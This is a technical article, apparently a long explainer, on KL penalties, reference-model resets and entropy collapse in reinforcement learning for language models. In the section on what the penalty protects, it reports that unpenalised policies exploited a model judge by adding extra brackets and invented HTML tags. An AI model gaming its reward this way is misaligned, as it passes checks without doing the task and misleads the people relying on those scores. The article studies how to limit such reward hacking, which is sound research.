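| Library | Settings for k1 in reward |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` left unset |
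| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

In verl, the value `"kl"` means k1. These are recommended settings, and a library's defaults may differ. The list also mentions Prime-RL, which seems to have removed its KL loss.

Hugging Face's TRL puts the penalty in the reward for PPO and in the loss for GRPO. Tang and Munos list TRL and Open Instruct among the projects that incorrect KL losses might affect. Users of TRL's GRPO trainer who raise $\beta$ above its default of 0 should therefore check their version's code to see which estimator it differentiates and whether it includes the weight $w$.

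Moving the penalty into the reward creates a new problem if GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, because the division cancels $\beta$ when all responses in a group earn the same task reward. Suppose four responses are all correct and have KL estimates of 8, 10, 10 and 12 nats. At $\beta=0.001$, their penalised rewards differ by at most 0.004, but after standardisation the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as at $\beta=1$. These advantages come entirely from the KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* avoided this in its main experiments by using leave-one-out advantages, which subtract the mean reward of the other responses without dividing by the standard deviation. Users who keep the division can compute the KL term separately and add it to the advantage afterwards.

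A short training run can check how the KL penalty is estimated and applied. The run starts from a checkpoint that has already moved away from the reference model, with every task reward set to zero so that only the penalty trains the policy. The KL, measured as the average of k1 on fresh samples, should fall. If it fluctuates without a trend, the penalty's gradient may average to zero, as it does when k1 is used directly as a loss term. If it rises steadily, the penalty has the wrong sign or is in the wrong place. The test does not distinguish forward from reverse KL, because both are smallest when the policy equals the reference model.

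## Is a KL penalty needed, and what does resetting the reference model do?

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, and researchers disagree about whether it should stay there. Many reasoning runs since 2025 have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* argues that staying close to the initial model makes sense when fitting a model to human preferences, but that the restriction is unnecessary when a model learns long chains of reasoning, because it moves far from its start anyway. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two families of open models, also dropped the penalty.

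The reference model also takes memory and compute. At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-parameter reference needs 64 GB, and the trainer has to run every response through it.

DAPO scored 50 on AIME without the penalty, so a run can succeed without it, but the score doesn't show that removing it helped. The experiments that trace the rise from 30 points to 50 add five changes one after another, and removing the penalty is not one of them. Runs without a penalty also have other restraints, among which Wang and colleagues name clipping, the filtering of zero-variance groups and the way rewards are normalised.

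### What the penalty protects

NVIDIA's work on prolonged reinforcement learning, known as ProRL, supports keeping the KL penalty. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that the case for dropping it often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write coherent reasoning, so training could degrade more of its existing ability.

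In NVIDIA's tests, plain GRPO without a KL penalty ($\beta=0$) lost most of its entropy early and never regained it, while a small penalty ($\beta=0.0001$) reduced the drop in entropy. Raising the upper clipping limit also helped, as did an entropy bonus that switches on when entropy falls below a target. The KL penalty is therefore one of several ways to preserve entropy, and NVIDIA combined it with the higher clipping limit.

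There is stronger evidence that a penalty limits exploitation of the reward, at least when the reward is easy to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the answer or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and scored the response. Both setups also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

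| Reward | Policy size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy unless it had a penalty. Unpenalised policies had learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers did not tune $\beta$ for these runs, so a value below the 0.05 they used might have done less harm under the rule. Each result for the larger model comes from a single run.

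Results were similar with a learned reward model. At all three model sizes, the penalty raised the share of responses that a GPT-4.1 Nano judge preferred to a reference answer on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the share rose from 44.2% to 52.8%.

There is less evidence that the penalty preserves abilities the reward does not test. *A Comedy of Estimators* found gains on science questions after mathematics training, but it compared one form of penalty with another. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats forgetting as the main risk of dropping the penalty. It also objects that the usual penalty preserves the reference model's wrong answers along with its right ones.

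### How a fixed reference stalls a run

If a correct answer earns 1 point, the penalised optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of answering correctly by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $q=10\%$ and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy solves it only 45% of the time. Beyond that point, any further gain in reward would increase the KL penalty by at least as much. The average gradients of the reward and the penalty therefore cancel, and the run stays at 45% even with more training.

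Liu and colleagues say that something like this happens in long runs: the KL term may come to dominate the loss, and the policy updates shrink. The share of the loss is weak evidence, however, because the reward part of the GRPO loss stays near zero even in a run that is learning well. The gradient is a better guide. Wang and colleagues give the factor that multiplies each token's log-probability gradient as

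$$\rho_t\hat A_t+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right),$$

for tokens that the clip leaves alone. If the policy has made a token more likely than it was under the reference model, the KL part lies between $-\beta$ and 0. At NVIDIA's $\beta$ of 0.0001, it is tiny beside an advantage of 1. To match that advantage, the reference model would have to give the token about 10,000 times the policy's probability. The penalty could therefore dominate through a few tokens that the policy has almost eliminated, or on batches where the reward gradient is very small. It is unlikely to do so through ordinary tokens.

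### The ProRL reset

A reference reset removes the accumulated penalty by moving the anchor. NVIDIA's procedure has five steps:

1. Train with GRPO and a small penalty against the current reference model.
2. Track KL, entropy, response length and scores on a held-out mix of mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and puzzle tasks.
3. When the held-out scores fall markedly or stop improving, copy a recent snapshot of the policy into the reference model.
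4. Reinitialise the optimiser's state.
5. Resume training, with changes to the data, reward or settings if the previous stage showed a need for them.

Some of the plateaus that led to a reset came with a sudden jump in KL. The fourth step, clearing the optimiser's running averages, matters because AdamW tracks each weight's average gradient and average squared gradient. After a burst of large gradients, the average of the squared gradient stays high for many updates and makes them smaller. Clearing the averages removes this effect, along with any momentum in the old direction.

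NVIDIA trained in eight stages. Near the end of the first, training became unstable and held-out scores fell, and extending the stage without a reset sharply lowered scores on Codeforces programming problems. After a reset with the same settings, scores improved again in the second stage. This is the project's clearest evidence for resets, because later stages also changed the data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt or the length limit.

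Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of resetting the reference model, because NVIDIA reset the optimiser at the same time. The KL coefficient $\beta$ was only 0.0001, so the optimiser reset could account for much of the recovery. A run that reset the optimiser but kept the old reference model would separate the two effects.

### Why repeated resets resemble a smaller β

In theory, the effect of resetting only the reference model is easy to calculate. Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. The first round ends at $\pi_1\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. This policy becomes the new reference, so the second round ends at

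$$\pi_2\ \propto\ \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}.$$

After $n$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_n\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{nr/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\,r/(\beta/n)},$$

which is exactly the optimum for the original reference with a penalty of $\beta/n$. The count is of completed rounds, so three rounds involve only two resets between them.

In the example with $q=10\%$ and $\beta=0.5$, the success rate is 45% after one round, 86% after two and 98% after three. A single round with $\beta=0.5/3$ also ends at 98%. If resets worked only by weakening the penalty, developers could choose a smaller $\beta$ instead.

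### Why resets can beat a falling β

Ackermann and colleagues tested this equivalence on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label preference data, trained a smaller reward model on those labels, and then used the smaller model to train the policy. They could therefore measure both the score the policy was optimising and the gold score it was meant to improve.

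They compared a fixed reference at $\beta=0.06$ with resets every 200 steps at $\beta=0.3$. By step 1,200, the two runs had similar scores from the training reward model, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had much higher gold scores. No other fixed $\beta$ they tried matched the resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ beat a constant $\beta$ but did worse than resetting.

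Their explanation is that each round ends in a region where the reward is more trustworthy, and the next reset anchors the policy there. After a reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient norm jumps. Once the reward levels off, the gradient norm falls and the training reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's own responses. The sharpness of the solution, which they measured as the largest loss of reward under 32 small random changes to the weights, also falls. Lowering $\beta$ without resetting leaves the anchor where it was, so nothing keeps the policy in the more trustworthy region.

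This account implies that a reset should come well after the reward has stopped rising. Longer rounds did give better results, though 400-step rounds took too much compute. Flatness and accuracy were only correlated in these runs. The comparisons with a smaller or falling $\beta$ used just one model, with a billion parameters.

The benefit also varied between tasks. The table gives the share of responses that the judge preferred to a reference answer, with $\beta$ tuned separately for each method.

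| Task | Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

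The AlpacaFarm runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps and could stop early, which may have left too few long rounds for resets to help. The researchers repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three different starting models and reward models, and resets beat the fixed reference in one.

### Keeping the best responses within reach

Resets may also help for a reason unrelated to errors in the reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study *coverage*, which they define as the average over prompts of

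$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{optimal responses}\mid x)}\right].$$

Coverage is the average number of attempts needed to sample an optimal response, so lower is better. A simple policy-gradient method can provably make coverage exponentially worse even while the mean reward rises.

For example, suppose the best response has a probability of 15% and earns 1 point, a slightly worse one has 50% and earns 0.95, and 100 others share the remaining 35% and earn 0. The gradient for each response's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward, so the second-best response's logit increases more because that response is more common. After one exact gradient step of size 1, the mean reward rises from 0.625 to 0.655, but the probability of the best response falls to 14.5%. In the worst case that Huang and colleagues construct, this probability keeps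 falling until the best response almost never appears, and learning stalls for an exponentially long time.

A KL penalty against the original model doesn't prevent this. To let the policy get close to the maximum reward, the penalty has to be weak, and in their construction a weak penalty pulls back noticeably only after coverage has collapsed. Resets allow a strong penalty in every round, because the policy has to make only a small improvement before the anchor moves. If every round ends close enough to its ideal optimum, the shortfall from the maximum reward after $n$ rounds is at most

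$$\frac{\beta\log(2C_{\mathrm{base}})}{n},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the coverage of the starting model. For most prompts, every policy along the way also produces an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did.

The "close enough" condition is strict. With $C_{\mathrm{base}}=6$ and ten rounds, the KL from the ideal optimum must stay below about 0.000008 nats for a whole response, and the coverage guarantee applies to at least 72% of prompts. To show that PPO-like algorithms can meet the condition efficiently, Huang and colleagues assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of the model's fixed internal features and that the reward is linear in those features. They also treat a response as one choice instead of a sequence of tokens. They illustrate the method on a toy problem with exact gradients.

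The theory also requires a much stronger penalty than NVIDIA used. For PPO without clipping, $\beta$ has to be roughly as large as the rewards. In the summarisation runs with resets, $\beta$ was tuned over values from 0.2 to 0.4, which are much closer to that size than NVIDIA's 0.0001. The theory therefore at best partly explains the ProRL results.

Some developers change which model the policy is kept close to without calling it a reset. Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the large models that keep a KL penalty. According to Huang and colleagues, however, Kimi K2's loss has no separate KL term and implicitly keeps the policy close to its own latest version instead of the original model.

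### What a reset gives up

Resetting the reference model to the current policy also copies the policy's faults. NVIDIA's trigger increases this risk, because a marked fall in held-out scores means the policy may already have degraded. In the third stage of that project, for example, the model began to repeat its answers and fail to stop. A reference model copied at that point would have the same fault, and the KL penalty would then make it harder to train out. It is safer to restart both the policy and the reference from a checkpoint saved before the decline.

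Resets also remove the limit on total drift. In the three-round example, the KL to the current reference is 0.09 nats after the last round, while the KL to the original model is 2.15 nats. This drift levels off once the policy solves the problem if the reward is verifiable, but with a learned reward model, further rounds keep moving probability towards the highest-scoring responses, whether or not those scores are accurate. Practitioners who use resets should therefore keep the original model and periodically measure the KL to it, along with performance on tasks outside the training data.

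### Restraints without a full KL penalty

Other methods try to keep the benefits of the penalty without anchoring the whole policy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes one called CoKL, which starts by splitting the forward KL into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{+})+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-}\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{-}).$$

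Here $q$ and $p$ are the two models' success rates, and the plus and minus signs mark their distributions over correct and incorrect responses. The first part penalizes any change in the success rate. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, the last part, which penalizes changes in the mix of wrong answers, has a weight of 90%.

CoKL penalises only changes in the mix of correct responses. At its optimum, the policy solves every problem and keeps the correct responses in the same proportions as the reference model, whereas the full penalty in the earlier example held the success rate to 45%. Before training, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and the program stores the responses that pass the check. The CoKL loss then raises the probability of the stored responses and lowers that of the policy's own correct responses, which keeps the mix stable while leaving the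 success rate free to change.

The loss uses only the stored text, so the reference model does not have to stay in memory, but the policy has to generate extra responses to the stored prompts. The method protects only abilities that a program can check, on prompts that the reference model sometimes solves. Its developers report that it balances learning and retention better than existing penalties, both in simulations and in language models of several sizes.

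Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which uses no reference model. It penalises the squared gradient norm, which steers training towards flat solutions directly instead of relying on repeated resets to find them. To apply the penalty, the trainer computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. In the researchers' mathematics runs, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

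The method beat both the KL penalty and no penalty in every GSM8K setting. With the model as judge, the larger policy reached 67.8%, compared with 55.5% with the KL penalty. On AlpacaFarm, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 59.2%, compared with 52.8%. These models are small. The reward can also be wrong in a flat region, in which case a low gradient norm would be misleading and the method could even encourage reward hacking.

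## Why does entropy collapse, and when is that harmful?

NVIDIA kept a small KL penalty partly because it slowed the loss of entropy. A two-token example shows where that loss comes from. If a policy gives token A a probability of 80% and token B 20%, its entropy is 0.50 nats. An update that rewards A and raises it to 90% cuts the entropy to 0.33 nats, while one that rewards B and lowers A to 70% raises the entropy to 0.61 nats.

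With a full vocabulary, the effect depends on how the token's probability compares with a threshold. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, show that raising one token's logit increases entropy if the token's probability is below $e^{-H}$ and reduces entropy if it is above. In the example, $e^{-0.50}$ is 0.61, which lies between the probabilities of B and A. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort training updates into the same four cases:

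| Token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Unlikely | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Entropy falls when the likelier tokens also have higher advantages; sampling them more often is not enough. Suppose a policy chooses token A with probability 0.8 and token B with probability 0.2. A policy-gradient update of size $s$ that rewards A lowers the entropy by about $0.089s$, while one that rewards B raises it by about $0.355s$. A is sampled four times as often, but each update on B has four times the effect, so the two effects would cancel on average if both tokens had the same advantage.

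### The covariance result

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this relation as a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the derivation step by step. When the logit $z_v$ of token $v$ rises slightly, entropy changes at a rate of $-\pi_v(\log\pi_v+H)$. Adding up the changes over the vocabulary gives

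$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_v\pi_v(\log\pi_v+H)\,\Delta z_v=-\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_v,\ \Delta z_v\big),$$

because the average of $\log\pi_v$ is $-H$. A plain policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ moves each logit by $\eta\,\pi_v A_v$, so

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_v,\ \pi_v A_v\big).$$

Suppose A is correct and earns 1 point, while B earns 0. The mean reward is 0.8, the advantages are 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, and the covariance is 0.071. A step with $\eta=0.1$ lowers the entropy by 0.007 nats. If B is correct instead, the entropy rises by the same amount. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which accounts for the steady decline in entropy.

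The second formula assumes small steps, advantages that average to zero at each position, and separate logits for every context, though a real model shares its weights across contexts.

Tests of the theory have given very different results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared the covariance with the change in entropy between saved checkpoints. The covariance correctly predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7%. Hao and colleagues tested Cui's estimate token by token on three models and found almost no relationship, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08. They attribute this to an assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own estimate, which also uses the entropy at each position, had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72.

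The two tests probably disagree because they cover different parts of the theory. Yu and colleagues' comparison uses the change in the logits, and the first formula is nearly a mathematical identity for those changes. Predicting the changes from advantages is much harder.

### The law linking reward to entropy

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to performance $R$ and entropy $H$ in runs that did nothing to preserve entropy:

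$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. The law predicts a performance ceiling of $b-a$ at zero entropy. Equal drops in entropy come with smaller gains as entropy falls. A drop from 0.6 to 0.3 nats adds $0.47a$ to performance, and a drop from 0.3 to 0 adds $0.35a$.

A 2025 blog summary of the paper describes experiments on eleven models from four families, with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, the policies lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual performance gain. The law gives the same percentages for a run whose entropy starts at 0.3 nats and ends near zero.

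However, a good fit does not show that losing entropy causes the gain, because both change steadily over the same run. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value of about 0.37 nats. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around that value, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO. The law therefore describes runs without intervention, and its ceiling need not apply to runs that control entropy.

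### How clipping lowers entropy

Clipping is a second cause of collapse because it restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. If the ratio of new to old probability has an upper limit of 1.2, a token's own gradient can raise its probability from 0.01 to only 0.012 before the next batch. A token at 0.90 never reaches the limit, since that would require a probability of 1.08. The limit therefore slows the increase in rare successful tokens that would raise entropy. With a limit of 1.28, the token at 0.01 could reach 0.0128 in one batch, and would need at least 16 batches to reach 0.50 instead of at least 22.

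When the advantage is negative, the lower limit of 0.8 on the probability ratio stops a token with probability 0.01 from being pushed below 0.008 by its own updates. This protects unlikely tokens and keeps entropy up.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effects of clipping on entropy by training with random rewards. When the advantages are independent of the responses, the reward doesn't change entropy on average, so any trend must have another source. With the upper and lower clips both at the usual 0.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Weakening the upper clip raised entropy, and weakening the lower clip reduced it.

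The proof requires most positions to have one dominant token. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 63% of positions had a top token with at least 99% probability before training, and 86% did after 360 steps. A model with randomly initialised weights, whose token probabilities are nearly uniform, kept its entropy roughly constant under the same random rewards.

The proof also assumes separate logits for each context, so Park and colleagues tested its result on a real network with true rewards. They copied the model and optimiser after one update, then varied only the clipping in the next update. The upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006, which helps explain why equal clipping limits reduce entropy overall.

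But clipping cannot be the whole explanation. With one update per batch, no ratio reaches the clipping limit, yet Jin and colleagues report that entropy still fell from 0.37 to 0.118. It fell to 0.023 with two updates per batch and to 0.018 with four. The extra updates raised mean accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks only from 44.1% to 45.0%.

### The role of positive advantages

Jin and colleagues attribute entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Entropy was 0.015 when they trained without negative advantages and 0.88 when they trained without positive ones. Hao and colleagues found the same contrast. Both groups point out that the policy mostly samples likely tokens, so rewarding correct responses mostly makes those tokens even more likely, while penalising incorrect responses flattens the distribution.

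The argument is incomplete because it ignores the larger effect of each unlikely token. For fresh samples from a single prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\mathrm{correct}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=\nabla P(\mathrm{correct})=-\nabla P(\mathrm{incorrect})=-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\mathrm{incorrect}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

On average, therefore, rewarding correct responses and penalising incorrect ones push the policy in the same direction. The difference in entropy must come from other features of training, such as sampling noise, the weight each prompt receives and repeated updates on one batch. Clipping is a likely contributor. The lower clip, which helps preserve entropy, has no effect without negative advantages, and the upper clip, which limits entropy, has no effect without positive ones.

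In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute entropy collapse more specifically to continued training on tokens the policy has already mastered. When they removed the gradients of tokens with a probability of at least 99% in correct responses, entropy rose in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, whereas it fell with ordinary training. Their method sets every probability ratio to 1, so clipping had no effect. The two-token calculation predicts this result, because removing those gradients prevents many small decreases in entropy and keeps the rare large increases.

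### Comparing the remedies

An *entropy bonus* adds $\lambda_H H$ to the objective, which rewards the policy for staying uncertain. The coefficient $\lambda_H$ is hard to set. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without trouble at a coefficient of 0.001. At 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40 and the model generated mostly meaningless tokens.

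A large vocabulary makes this overshoot easy. If a policy is certain of one token and moves 1% of its probability to one good alternative, entropy rises by 0.056 nats. If it spreads the same 1% evenly over 100,000 absurd tokens, entropy rises by 0.171 nats, so the bonus increases about three times as much. With a 1% chance of nonsense at each token, a 1,000-token response contains about ten nonsense tokens, and each one makes the text that follows less predictable.

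Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, restricts the entropy bonus to plausible tokens at the most uncertain positions. It also penalises the squared distance from the starting entropy, which discourages entropy from rising as well as falling. Averaged over individual responses on five mathematics benchmarks, SIREN scored 46.1%, compared with 44.5% for the ordinary bonus and 44.2% for no bonus.

Raising the upper clip limit requires changing only one setting, and DAPO's recipe includes this change. Park and colleagues removed the upper clip when training a 7-billion-parameter model and repeated the experiment three times. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, known as pass@32, rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while the average score of a single attempt barely changed.

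*Clip-Cov* and *KL-Cov*, the remedies from Cui and colleagues, act on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. A token's contribution is

$$c_t=\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t)-\overline{\log\pi_\theta}\big)\big(\hat A_t-\overline{A}\big),$$

where the bars mark averages over the batch. It is large and positive for a likely token with a high advantage, and also for an unlikely token with a very low one. Clip-Cov removes the gradients of some high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. On their results page, verl's *Recipe* (2025), Cui and colleagues report these average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

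| Model | GRPO | Higher upper clip | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

Other groups have not consistently reproduced the gain at 7 billion parameters. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the baseline scored 44.2%, KL-Cov 44.5% and Clip-Cov 43.0%. The only evidence for the larger gain at 32 billion parameters comes from the developers.

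Practitioners can also give less weight to tokens with positive advantages. Jin and colleagues lower this weight by 0.05 at each step when entropy is below a target and raise it by 0.05 otherwise, keeping it between 0 and 1. Du and colleagues leave out only the mastered tokens, and only while entropy is below the target.

Jin and colleagues make a broad comparison on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and average the scores over five mathematics benchmarks. Mean accuracy is the average over 64 attempts at each problem, and pass@64 counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

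| Method | Entropy | Mean accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper clip limit of 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.20 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Reweighted positive tokens, target 0.20 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
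| Random removal of some positive tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |

Every remedy raised pass@64, but mean accuracy hardly depended on entropy, staying within 3 points across these runs while entropy varied 30-fold. The last row suggests that choosing tokens precisely matters little for mean accuracy, though Clip-Cov did better on pass@64. Small differences in pass@64 are weak evidence, because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and solving one more of those problems adds 0.7 points to the average.

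Jin and colleagues do not include *sampling temperature* in this comparison. Raising it makes the rollouts more varied without changing the weights. If two tokens have probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 raises the rarer token's probability to about 1%, so the policy gets about ten times as many chances to learn from it.

Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 also makes absurd tokens more likely. If 100,000 tokens each had a one-in-a-billion probability at temperature 1, together they would make up about 9% of sampled tokens at 1.5, instead of 0.01%. A moderate increase is safer, and the trainer has to compute the samples' probabilities at the same temperature used to generate them.

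### Runaway entropy

Entropy can also rise without limit, and most remedies for collapse can cause this if they are too strong. Du and colleagues raised the upper clip limit to 1.28 in runs where successive versions of the policy wrote different segments of each response, and entropy exploded. Masking mastered tokens at every step also made entropy climb continuously, so they switch the mask off when entropy is above a target. In Jin and colleagues' runs with a limit of 1.28, more updates per batch made entropy rise faster, which is the opposite of what more updates do under ordinary clipping.

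The distribution of entropy across token positions is a better sign of a dangerous rise than the average alone. Jin and colleagues' run without positive advantages reached an average of 0.88 nats and still averaged 42.7% on the mathematics benchmarks. In Jiang and colleagues' starting model, only a few tokens had high entropy, often words such as "Once" or "Then" that set the direction of the reasoning. After entropy exploded, almost every position had high entropy. A practitioner can log the median entropy as well as the mean, since a few uncertain positions affect the median much less.

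In such a run, the first thing to reduce is any entropy bonus, and the second is an unusually high upper clip limit. Controls that aim for a target entropy are safer than a constant push towards more entropy, but the choice of target also affects accuracy. In the comparison above, mean accuracy with the adaptive bonus was 2.3 points higher at a target of 0.37 than at 0.20.

### When low entropy does no harm

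Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training. The table compares GTPO with GRPO and the starting models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy is based on one response per problem, with the model always picking its most likely token.

| Model | Accuracy: start | GRPO | GTPO | Pass@64: start | GRPO | GTPO |
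|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 48.6% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 92.8% | 93.0% | 85.6% |
| 7B | 36.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 94.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |

GTPO kept nearly all of GRPO's accuracy gain, but at both model sizes it had the lowest pass@64 among the methods that reported it. Collapse therefore does little harm when a user needs one good answer per problem, but is more harmful when they sample many answers and check them. It also hinders further RL, because GRPO has little to compare when a policy gives 16 nearly identical responses.

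A fall in total entropy does not show which kind of variety the policy has lost. Since the verifier marks each response $Y$ as correct or incorrect, its entropy splits exactly into three parts:

$$H(Y)=H(R)+p\,H(Y\mid\mathrm{correct})+(1-p)\,H(Y\mid\mathrm{incorrect}),$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about success. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, choosing evenly among 4 correct responses or 64 incorrect ones. Its entropy is 3.47 nats. If training removes every incorrect response and keeps the four correct ones equally likely, entropy falls by 60% to 1.39 nats without any loss of useful variety. If training also removes three of the correct responses, entropy falls to zero.

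Yu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. On questions where a policy produced both correct and incorrect responses, the incorrect ones had higher token entropy in all 12 trained models, and the difference was statistically clear in 10. Higher accuracy would therefore tend to lower average entropy by itself.

To measure useful variety directly, they grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies. Trained models kept 84% to nearly 100% of the starting number, and GTPO kept the least at both model sizes. Models that kept more strategies also tended to have higher pass@64, although this comparison includes only six models at one size and five at the other.

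Entropy collapse can also make a model overconfident. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probability of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. The effect was stronger in their runs with lower entropy. Overconfidence harms any application that uses the model's probabilities to decide when to trust an answer.

### A collapse that entropy control did not prevent

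The worst failure in Yu and colleagues' comparison came from Clip-Cov, a method designed to prevent entropy collapse. The 7-billion-parameter run's MATH500 score fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Responses grew to the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The results table lists 72.8% for the step-3,600 checkpoint, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the collapse is clear with either figure.

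During the failure, the responses within most groups all received the same reward, which left no signal to learn from, and Clip-Cov's covariance rule selected no tokens. Clip-Cov only removes gradients, so it could not supply the missing signal. This explains why the run did not recover, but it does not explain what started the fall.

Each method had only one run per model size, so the result does not show that Clip-Cov is generally unstable. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the best average accuracy. Verma, who recommends Clip-Cov, also reports a run with it in which early scores were good but response length later collapsed. In his run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated. Practitioners therefore need to monitor response length, reward spread and the share of properly finished answers even when entropy looks normal.

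### When stable entropy hides a failure

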